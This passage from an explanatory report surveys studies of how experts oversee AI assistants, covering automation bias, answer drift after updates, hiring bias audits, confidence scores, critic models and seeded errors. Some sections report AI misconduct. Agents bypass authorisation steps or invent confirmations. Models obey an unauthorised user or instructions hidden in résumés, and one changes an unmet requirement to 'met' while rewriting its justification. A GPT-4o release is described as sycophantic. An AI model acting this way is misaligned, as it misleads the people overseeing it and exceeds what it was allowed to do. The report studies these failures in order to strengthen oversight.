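Experts can also make the assistant a weaker check on their judgment by giving their opinion first. In the same set of hospital cases, the models first worked alone, then received an expert's reasoning and instructions to do their own analysis. The share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the expert's possible diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Some of this may be improvement, but some is probably copying. When the expert's list lacked the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o was 29.8 percentage points less likely to include it than when it worked alone.

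The researchers therefore recommend that clinicians get the model's opinion before giving their own, at least with models that easily change their answers to agree with the user. This prevents the clinician from influencing the model, but the clinician may then anchor on the model's answer. A clinician could avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis privately, asking the assistant without revealing it, then comparing the two. This takes longer, and the study didn't test it.

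### What experience does buy

Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. Of the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists classified five or six correctly on average, and inexperienced ones two or three. The moderately experienced group did barely better than the inexperienced one, so most of the benefit appeared only in the very experienced group. Dratsch and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions of too high a category led inexperienced radiologists much further from the correct category than very experienced ones.

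*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found even stronger resistance among very experienced readers. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without marks from AI software. Some of the marks were false alarms that pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable when the marks were hidden, but only 23.3% when they were shown. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

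So some experts may resist some kinds of wrong suggestion completely. But each of these percentages comes from just 30 ratings, and the result covers only false alarms. In the British screening study, qualified readers did much worse when the software failed to mark a cancer. Experience also seems to offer little protection against the low-prevalence effect. The BCG study, as Walsh describes it, doesn't compare senior consultants with junior ones.

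The benefit of expertise may be smaller for text. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can independently judge the image in front of them, but a nurse who doubts a drafted reply may first have to open the patient's record.

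## Faults that no single output shows

A nurse who checks every draft against the patient's record can still miss some faults, because each draft is acceptable on its own. An assistant may answer the same question differently on different days, treat some groups of people worse than others, change after an update, or break a rule while producing a correct result. Fixing one fault can also cause new mistakes where nobody is checking. To find these faults, someone has to compare many outputs or look at what the assistant did before it answered.

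### Different answers to the same question

Suppose the returns manager asks an assistant for the five main complaints in last month's customer messages and gets a sensible list. A colleague asks the same question about the same messages and gets another sensible list, but only two complaints appear on both. Each of them sees only one list and has no reason to doubt it.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured how often this happens with eight leading models. They gave each model the same 100 customer-support records and asked it three questions, ten times each. Software then matched themes with similar names, and the researchers calculated what they call theme churn for each pair of answers:

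theme churn = 1 − (2 × matched themes) / (themes in both answers together)

The manager and her colleague have ten themes in total, including two matching pairs, so their churn is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The most stable model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.88.

The figures depend on how similar two names must be to count as a match. When the researchers ran Fable again, its churn was 0.55 by their usual standard, 0.36 with looser matching and 0.81 with stricter matching. Some of the churn may therefore be rewording, but about a third of the themes had no match even by the loosest standard.

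Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.77 on 1,000 records even when its prompt told it to use standard labels and keep the themes separate. Churn fell to 0.10 when the software had already sorted every record into permanent categories and the model only had to look them up. The number of records under each matching theme also stopped changing between runs. But Bagal and colleagues measured only stability. If the software files leaking kettles under "delivery problems", every report will repeat the mistake, so someone like the manager should check the categories.

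### What a recruiter can't see in one file

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four models that anyone can download, using 14 job descriptions from India in fields such as software, law and medicine. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications. The researchers then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen domain experts compared some pairs of these résumés, and about 80% of their judgments matched the intended order.

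Each model assessed each of the 210 résumés 20 times. The researchers also varied whether the models gave a shortlisting decision, a score, a checklist of qualifications, or a comparison with other candidates. In further tests, they changed the order of the résumés and the candidates' names.

When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. A recruiter who read the chosen résumé would usually find a plausible candidate and no sign that the other would have been chosen if the order had been reversed.

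The results on names are less clear. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting between candidates with surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, and candidates with other surnames. Some individual pairs differed sharply, though. On a software résumé with two required qualifications missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. For another pair, Nemotron did the reverse, giving 78 to the candidate with the protected-group surname and 55 to the other. The researchers picked out these pairs afterwards, so the gaps may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the names.

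A parallel test with first names common among five ethnic groups in the United States found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron's scores. Nemotron's median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Either score would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one.

The audit also found faults that a recruiter could catch in one file. When models filled in a checklist, they detected a missing required qualification between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer in every run even after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé, although the résumé's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5.

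| Fault | What a recruiter needs in order to see it |
|---|---|
| The model overlooks a missing qualification | The résumé and the job description |
| The winner depends on the order of the files | The same comparison run in both orders |
| The score depends on the name | The same résumé scored many times under different names |
| A score of 60 means "shortlist" for one model and "reject" for another | Many scores and shortlisting decisions from each model |

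The résumés were artificial, and no recruiters took part in the screening. The audit therefore shows what these models can do wrong, but not how many real candidates lose out or how often recruiters correct the result.

### Changes after an update

A deployer may not know that its model has changed. DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer names that refer to a particular version, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. An engineer can reduce the risk by choosing a version-specific name, but the provider can still change the filters or hidden instructions around the model. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the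 same model the company had evaluated.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October, both run under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour in long conversations was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Different teams ran the two tests, but their results for GPT-4o were similar, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

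*RADE* (2026) describes a simple check for drift. The deployer runs a fixed set of requests before and after each update and calculates the share that end in a different kind of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a transfer to staff. The check will detect that a shop's assistant now passes a customer with a leaking kettle to an employee instead of giving a refund. It will miss an answer that now gives the refund period as 14 days instead of 30, so someone also has to score the content.

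Some answers will change even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Suppose the manager runs the old version twice on 200 test messages and gets different outcomes on six of them. Eight changes after an update would mean little, but 40 would be worth investigating.

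Single failures are hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a piece of database code passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers suspected a silent change in the infrastructure, but ordinary variation could also explain the difference.

A fixed set of tests can also miss a change that nobody thought to test for. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, or too eager to please and agree with users. The model had generally done well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but no pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A deployer should probably record that kind of unease from its own experts, even when they can't point to a faulty reply.

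### Whether physicians notice a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts would notice if an AI they were using got much worse. The participants were 48 physicians in Germany, counting 18 final-year medical students. The AI was a classifier that labelled recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, not a language model, and the physicians worked in a laboratory without a patient to examine.

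Each physician judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but set its advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where they could have got every answer right by doing the opposite of the AI's advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed in any way, 18 (37.5%) said it had.

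Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. This resembles the private diagnosis suggested in the previous section as a protection against anchoring. These physicians did no better overall than those who saw the advice first, and in the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for the other group. With only 24 people in each group, chance may account for much of that gap.

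Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so in the later blocks they were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Automation bias is one likely reason. Another is self-doubt, because their confidence in their first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues offer this second explanation tentatively and suggest that the advertised 96% may have encouraged the self-doubt.

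The physicians rejected some bad advice, since they outperformed the AI in the last three blocks. In the first block, they also rejected good advice and did worse than the AI would have done alone.

A real decline would probably be slower and less complete. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two faults. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for the overall decline, because the unaided answers were steady. The results might also differ for an assistant that explains its answers. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice such failures, because they can follow totals across many patients.

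### Rules broken on the way to a good result

An assistant that takes actions can reach the correct result in an unacceptable way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Its examples include agents that bypass an authorisation step or invent a confirmation. Tests that check only the final result give such an agent the same score as one that followed every step.

In the kitchenware shop, the assistant might correctly give store credit for the toaster but open the aunt's order history without permission. The reply to the customer would look correct. The manager could find the problem only in a log of the assistant's actions, and only if someone had set up the software to keep one.

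Roy and colleagues tested a related problem in hiring, in which a user without the necessary authority told the model to drop a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. With no rule about who could change the criteria, the models complied 65% of the time. The rate fell to 6% when the prompt specified what each user could do, and fell further when the software also marked off the user's text from the official instructions.

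The researchers also compared the models' written assessments with and without such interference, some of which came from instructions hidden in résumés. The interference reversed the decision in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and in all 93 the justification also had a new problem. In one example, the model changed an unmet requirement to "met" and adjusted its explanation to fit. A hiring manager who read only that assessment would think the candidate was qualified, and would have to open the résumé to see that the requirement was unmet.

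### How many outputs to review

A deployer can estimate the assistant's fault rate by reviewing a random sample of outputs, but a sample with no faults only puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that n outputs contain no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n reviews without a fault, the upper limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

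For 300 clean reviews, that limit is 1%, so an assistant that sends 8,000 replies a month could still send 80 faulty ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only a third, as in Biro's simulation, 300 clean reviews provide about as much evidence as 100 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 3%.

Detecting a change takes far more work. Suppose the fault rate was p₁ before an update and is p₂ after it. The number of reviews needed in each period is roughly:

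n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

| Fault rate rises from 2% to | Reviews needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 3,820 |
| 4% | about 1,140 |
| 6% | about 370 |
| 10% | about 135 |

The deployer needs 1,140 reviews before the update and another 1,140 after it. At three minutes per review, each set takes 57 hours. If reviewers catch only half of the faults, they will see a rise from 1% to 2% instead of from 2% to 4%, and will need about 2,300 reviews in each period. A nurse who reads 30 drafts a day has almost no chance of noticing that the fault rate has doubled.

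The same formula applies when comparing two groups of people. If an assistant makes mistakes in 2% of replies to native speakers and 4% of replies to non-native speakers, a deployer needs about 1,140 replies to each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many is difficult if one group rarely uses the assistant.

A well-tested LLM judge can do much of this reviewing. Running the same test messages before and after an update is more efficient than drawing two fresh samples, because the reviewer can focus on the replies that changed. To test for unequal treatment, an engineer can send the same request many times, changing only the name.

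### Adobe's incident framework

*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Adobe looks for faults in an assistant that helps marketers use one of its products. Users were a poor source of warnings. They gave no feedback on 76% of interactions, and one person supplied about 30% of all the feedback. An early version of the assistant made errors in over half of its answers, but user surveys didn't suggest a rate anywhere near that high.

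The team therefore began to classify errors by whether the user could recognise them and get past them:

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | A convincing explanation with no basis |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong and the user can't get a correct one | A generic error message |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong but the user can get a correct one | A misunderstood question that works after rephrasing |

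*Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) places the errors that users can't see at the most serious level, with a target of under 5%.

At Adobe, people without engineering skills do much of the checking. Annotators with some training in the product read real conversations and answer fairly objective questions about them, and the team uses the answers to work out how severe each error is. Experts settle disagreements. Adobe also asks its own subject experts to try to provoke errors with complex questions, and uses a leaderboard to keep them interested.

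Engineers have to do most of the work that follows. The assistant has several parts, including a search of the product documentation and models that classify the user's question. Someone who knows how these parts fit together must work out whether a wrong answer came from the search, the model or a gap in the documentation. Engineers also built the method for selecting conversations to check. It compares numerical representations of the questions and answers to find a sample that resembles the whole, and 450 conversations chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as 640 chosen at random.

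Adobe's assistant was giving convincing but wrong answers to questions outside its subject, so the team added a classifier to reject such questions. This removed most of those errors, but the classifier also rejected some legitimate questions. A reviewer who looked only at the original problem would have called the repair a success. The team couldn't quickly make the classifier more accurate, so it let users override a rejection, which reduced wrongful rejections from Severity 1 to Severity 2 errors.

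Adobe now tries to catch such side effects before release. It keeps a set of real questions with expert-approved labels, updates the set every quarter, and bars teams from using it during development. Before launching a change, engineers rerun the questions, and people focus on the answers or internal decisions that have changed.

In both papers, the company describes its own work, and the published breakdown of errors before and after the repair uses illustrative numbers. The papers show how a deployer can organise this work, but not how many errors it prevents. Most small businesses couldn't copy the whole system, but the returns manager could keep 50 old messages with the replies she would approve, including a few on subjects unrelated to the latest repair. She could have whoever maintains the assistant run these messages before each change.

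## Tools that direct an expert's attention

A reviewer with three minutes for a draft can't check every statement in it. Software can help by marking the statements that most need checking, or by making each check quicker. But reviewers may then be less careful with whatever it leaves unmarked, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have been when the AI missed a cancer.

### Confidence scores

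Some assistants score each output for how likely it is to be right, so that the reviewer can spend more time on the low-scoring ones. This can expose errors where the model rated several answers as similarly likely, but not errors where it gave a wrong answer a high score.

The main field evidence comes from accounting. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI bookkeeping software, which suggests how to classify a transaction and gives a confidence score. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept entries the software had flagged as uncertain.

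Other accounts of the study are more cautious. The trade publication CFO Dive reports the researchers' view that less experienced accountants may follow the AI "even when its confidence is low", or may underuse its suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* suggests that experienced accountants may have gained more from the software because they were better at reading the scores. None of the three accounts gives figures for how much more often the experienced accountants intervened.

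An economist's blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), quotes the paper's finding that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which record income or costs before any money moves and take more judgment. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that experienced accountants are choosier about where they rely on AI.

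Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. But they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from other accountants to begin with. Their ledgers were also 12% more detailed, but a detailed ledger can still have transactions in the wrong accounts.

Choi and Xie added an experiment to avoid the problem of self-selection. In its registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), they planned for about 300 accountants, with 50 working with AI, 50 without it and 200 answering a survey. In a pilot, those with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. But MIT Sloan also quotes the researchers as observing that accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions. The pilot is an early sign that AI errors can get past accountants, but it doesn't provide an estimate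 of how many do.

A score also has to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the outputs are right. About 70% of the entries scored at 70%, for example, should be correct. Suppose the software categorises 1,000 transactions and makes 100 errors. It scores 800 of the transactions at 95% and the other 200 at 70%. An accountant has time to check only the 200 lower-scored ones, and she recognises every error she looks at.

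| Scores | Errors among the 800 | Errors among the 200 | Errors she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 40 | 60 | 60 of 100 |
| Unrelated to accuracy | 80 | 20 | 20 of 100 |

In the second case, she would have done as well by picking 200 transactions at random. Calibration alone isn't enough either. If the software scored every transaction at 90%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but she couldn't use them to decide where to look.

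A deployed model's confidence scores can be nearly useless for deciding which outputs an expert should check. *SenseAI* (2026) describes 1,439 AI judgments about the sentiment of financial information, 78% of them by GPT-5.2. The model's confidence scores averaged 65.6%, and about 71% of them were in the sixties. Human reviewers corrected outputs with a score of 70% about as often as those with a score of 60%.

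A Google DeepMind team had more success with a different kind of score. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

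Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and people succeeded where it failed on only 8.9% of the questions. Both teams recruited ordinary people online, and experts would probably have corrected more of the answers. But experts can't help if the scores don't direct them to the model's mistakes. A deployer can check this with little effort by comparing the scores on a few hundred past outputs with an expert's verdicts.

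### Explanations written by the model

An explanation lets an expert look for the step where the reasoning goes wrong. It can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

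Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from seeing only a diagnosis (5.0 points) or a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, using its first choice when it gave a list. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

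| What GPT-4 supplied | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about equally often with the reasoning and with no real explanation, so the reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept correct ones. They also agreed with correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained an error (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%), which suggests they weren't checking the steps very closely.

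Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but it remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

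The list's poor result is striking because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of a sixth. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the last column compares different sets of cases. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4's influence.

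Explanations had a clearer downside for people without expertise. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 adults in the United States answered difficult two-choice factual questions after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation by GPT-4o, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
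|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. Participants did better when a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself. For example, an explanation for the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Experts can therefore benefit from checking whether an explanation supports its conclusion, but a consistent explanation is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

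### Links from each statement to its source

Links to sources are meant to help reviewers catch fabrications and conflicts with the record, which they can often find only by opening the source. In the experiment with factual questions, adding sources alone raised participants' accuracy by ten points when the AI was wrong, although they opened a source only about 28% of the time.

Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit from showing evidence without a verdict. Their raters judged the sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about. When its verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right,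 but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, the unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together reduced accuracy. Experienced professionals may resemble the practised raters more than the new ones, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a display that helps newcomers will also help experts.

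The largest measured effect of links comes from medical notes. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a display that puts a GPT-4 summary beside the original note. When the reader moves the cursor over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note is highlighted. Twenty people, mostly from a council of patients and families, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 fabrications. They answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without the links and 70% with them, and the links also made them faster. With summaries that physicians had already checked, accuracy rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

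The questions were designed to be tricky and directed readers to the faulty passages, whereas a nurse with a real draft gets no such guidance. Most participants were also not medical experts, and a clinician would probably start well above 12.5% and gain less.

Medical reviewers checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. A bad link can reassure a reader who sees the highlighted passage but doesn't read it. Even experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate a typical 150-word summary and its links.

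Links can't show that a source is out of date, or that a statement is true but unsuitable for the patient. They also don't reveal omissions, because each link starts from a sentence in the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues' display partly addresses this problem by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every passage of the note that the summary covers, then look at the rest. The study didn't test whether people find omissions this way.

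### A second model as critic

A second model can read the source and the draft and flag what seems to be missing or unsupported. This is one of the few tools aimed directly at omissions, but it produces many false alarms. When two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions flagged by *OmitEHR*, at least one clinician considered 56.4% of them clinically meaningful, and both did for 28.4%. For a more ordinary LLM judge, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%.

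The clinicians in that test judged flags, whereas Bedi and colleagues compared clinicians' reviews of drafts with and without them. Their critic flags important source sentences that are probably missing from the summary, and summary sentences that the source doesn't support. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, and the researchers randomly chose which ones had flags.

| | Without flags | With flags |
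|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked or the critic flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Fabricated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The researchers' main result is the rise to 79.0%, but that figure counts an omission as covered even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own catch rate rose by about ten points, which could be due to chance. They edited flagged fabrications no more often than unflagged ones, so the flags probably don't explain the improvement in the third row. In GPT-5's assessment of the finished summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. So there is no good evidence yet that this critic improves what goes into the record.

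Each review with flags for omissions had about 25 of them, of which only four or five (17.7%) matched an omission in the answer key. The other 20 or so counted as false alarms, but only 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks matched the key either. GPT-5 wrote the key using a single human summary of each document as a guide, so the key may leave out things that a reasonable clinician would want. The three clinicians were also co-authors of the study, and they used an earlier version of the critic.

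A critic saves more reading when the source is short. In one example, a man with heart failure visits his doctor, and the critic flags 6 of the 38 lines of conversation as missing from the summary. Two are real omissions, including that he has no vision problems after cataract surgery, and the summary already covers the other four. To miss less than 15% of omissions on average, the critic had to flag 29% of the lines in such conversations but 66% of the sentences in long hospital records, which leaves a clinician little reason to use it instead of reading the whole record.

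Reviewers also have to notice when the critic is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos, and experts then checked that output. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They rarely changed their own ratings of the videos, though they often recognised that something was wrong with the judge's output.

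### Errors planted on purpose

Seeded errors encourage reviewers to keep looking, but don't point them to a particular fault. Airport security has long used them under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who report it see a message that it was a test, and those who let it through are shown what they missed.

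Showing screeners threats more often and giving them immediate feedback both address the low-prevalence effect. The one remedy that improved detection in the laboratory combined these two measures. The benefit is harder to establish at real checkpoints, because a missed weapon usually leaves no record.

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells an assistant called Draft One that writes a first draft of a police report from the camera's audio. Police departments can choose to have it insert obvious errors, which officers must remove before submitting the report. No published trial appears to have measured whether this makes officers catch more real mistakes. An officer can spot an absurd sentence by skimming, but has to remember the event or replay the recording to notice that the draft attributes a statement to the wrong person.

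Seeded errors therefore need to resemble the faults that matter, such as a plausible wrong dose or a missing allergy. Such errors are dangerous in live work, so software has to stop any that the reviewer misses before they reach a patient or customer. The deployer should also tell reviewers that it seeds errors, or they may feel tricked when they find out.

Realistic seeded errors would also let a deployer estimate something that daily work otherwise hides, which is how many real faults get through. Suppose the returns manager plants 40 errors in a month's drafts. Her staff catch 24 of them (60%) and also correct 18 real faults. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, then:

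real faults = 18 / 0.60 = 30

So an estimated 12 real faults reached customers. With only 40 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so staff may have missed between 6 and 22 faults. The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted errors are. If real faults are harder to spot and staff catch only 30% of them, there were 60 and staff missed 42. As with the earlier formula, the manager should calculate this separately for omissions and wrong facts.

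### Trying the assistant outside live records

A test environment, or sandbox, lets experts see how an assistant behaves before it can affect anyone. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* (Gleason, 2026) describes one at Johns Hopkins University for tools that handle patients' messages. It contains 6,941 real requests for medical advice from the accounts of 497 older adults and is not connected to the live patient records.

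Staff can load a past conversation and compare it with a version that includes the AI's suggestions. They can also paste in a message, choose a task and see the result beside the original text. GPT-4.1 can identify whether the patient or a carer wrote the message, separate clinical questions from administrative ones, flag urgent messages and draft a reply. Staff can try prompts with no examples, one example or several, which might expose a problem like Cho's wandering buses before any patient sees it. They can also process a file of messages at once and download the results. Running all four tasks takes about five seconds per message and costs at most about four cents.

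The sandbox helps experts find faults that they can't find by reading a prompt. The team saw GPT-4.1 attribute messages to a carer when the patient had only mentioned a spouse. Some draft replies were long and generic and didn't address the patient's concern. Software that invents difficult cases could supplement the stored messages, but real messages include things that neither an expert nor a model would come up with.

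Six clinicians, including a nurse who sorts patient messages, took part in informal walkthroughs, along with a group of carers, patient advocates and researchers. They liked the idea but said they needed more information about each patient to judge the replies. Without it, a correct detail from the patient's record can look like a fabrication, as the plant-based diet did at UCHealth. Opening the sandbox also required some knowledge of the programming language Python, so many of its intended users would need a colleague to start it.

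To protect privacy, the software masks names, dates and other identifying details before a message reaches the model. In a check, it missed 4 of 82 identifiers, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential. It also masked some drug names by mistake. If a reply in the sandbox fails to mention a patient's medication, the model might still mention it in live use, where the name would not be masked.

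Gleason reports that the system works technically, but not how accurate its outputs are or whether prompts improved after staff used it. The sandbox can't yet import patients' age, race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the drafts are worse for some groups. People are also paying attention to the assistant when they use the sandbox, so the results are little evidence of how many of the same faults a nurse would catch at the end of a shift.

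## What training changes

Tools can point a reviewer to a doubtful statement, but the reviewer still has to judge it, so a deployer may also pay for training. A course can aim to help people get better results from the assistant, recognise its faults, or write better specifications. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A nurse who learns to ask for shorter, warmer replies will get better drafts, but she may still miss a wrong dose in one.

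### Better results from the assistant

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty licensed physicians took part and 58 finished. All of them had already taken a course on using language models. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required the course to last at least 10 hours and to cover writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, says the course lasted 20 hours and also covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes.

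The physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4o alongside their usual resources averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only the usual resources. The adjusted gap was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

This is a large benefit from GPT-4o, but it doesn't show what the course contributed, because everyone took it. Measuring that would require a group of untrained physicians with GPT-4o. The Pakistani physicians gained much more than those in the earlier trial that Sánchez describes, who barely benefited from access to GPT-4, but training may not explain the difference. The physicians in the earlier trial had less to gain, since they did far better unaided, and they used an older model. That trial's researchers suggested ineffective prompting as one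 reason for the small gain, but Sánchez points out that they didn't test this.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so even 20 hours of training didn't teach them to make full use of it. According to LUMS, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that it seems to have missed. An overseer is most useful in such cases, but the trial can't show whether the course made physicians better at spotting them.

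Studies of shorter courses also fail to separate the effect of training from the effect of using the AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* describes 326 physicians who took a test, attended a 90-minute online course, and then took a similar test with GPT-4's help. Their scores rose, but GPT-4 could have raised them without the course. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group had five minutes of training on ChatGPT and then used it, while the other had five minutes of training on searching the medical literature and did not use ChatGPT.

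### The BCG course

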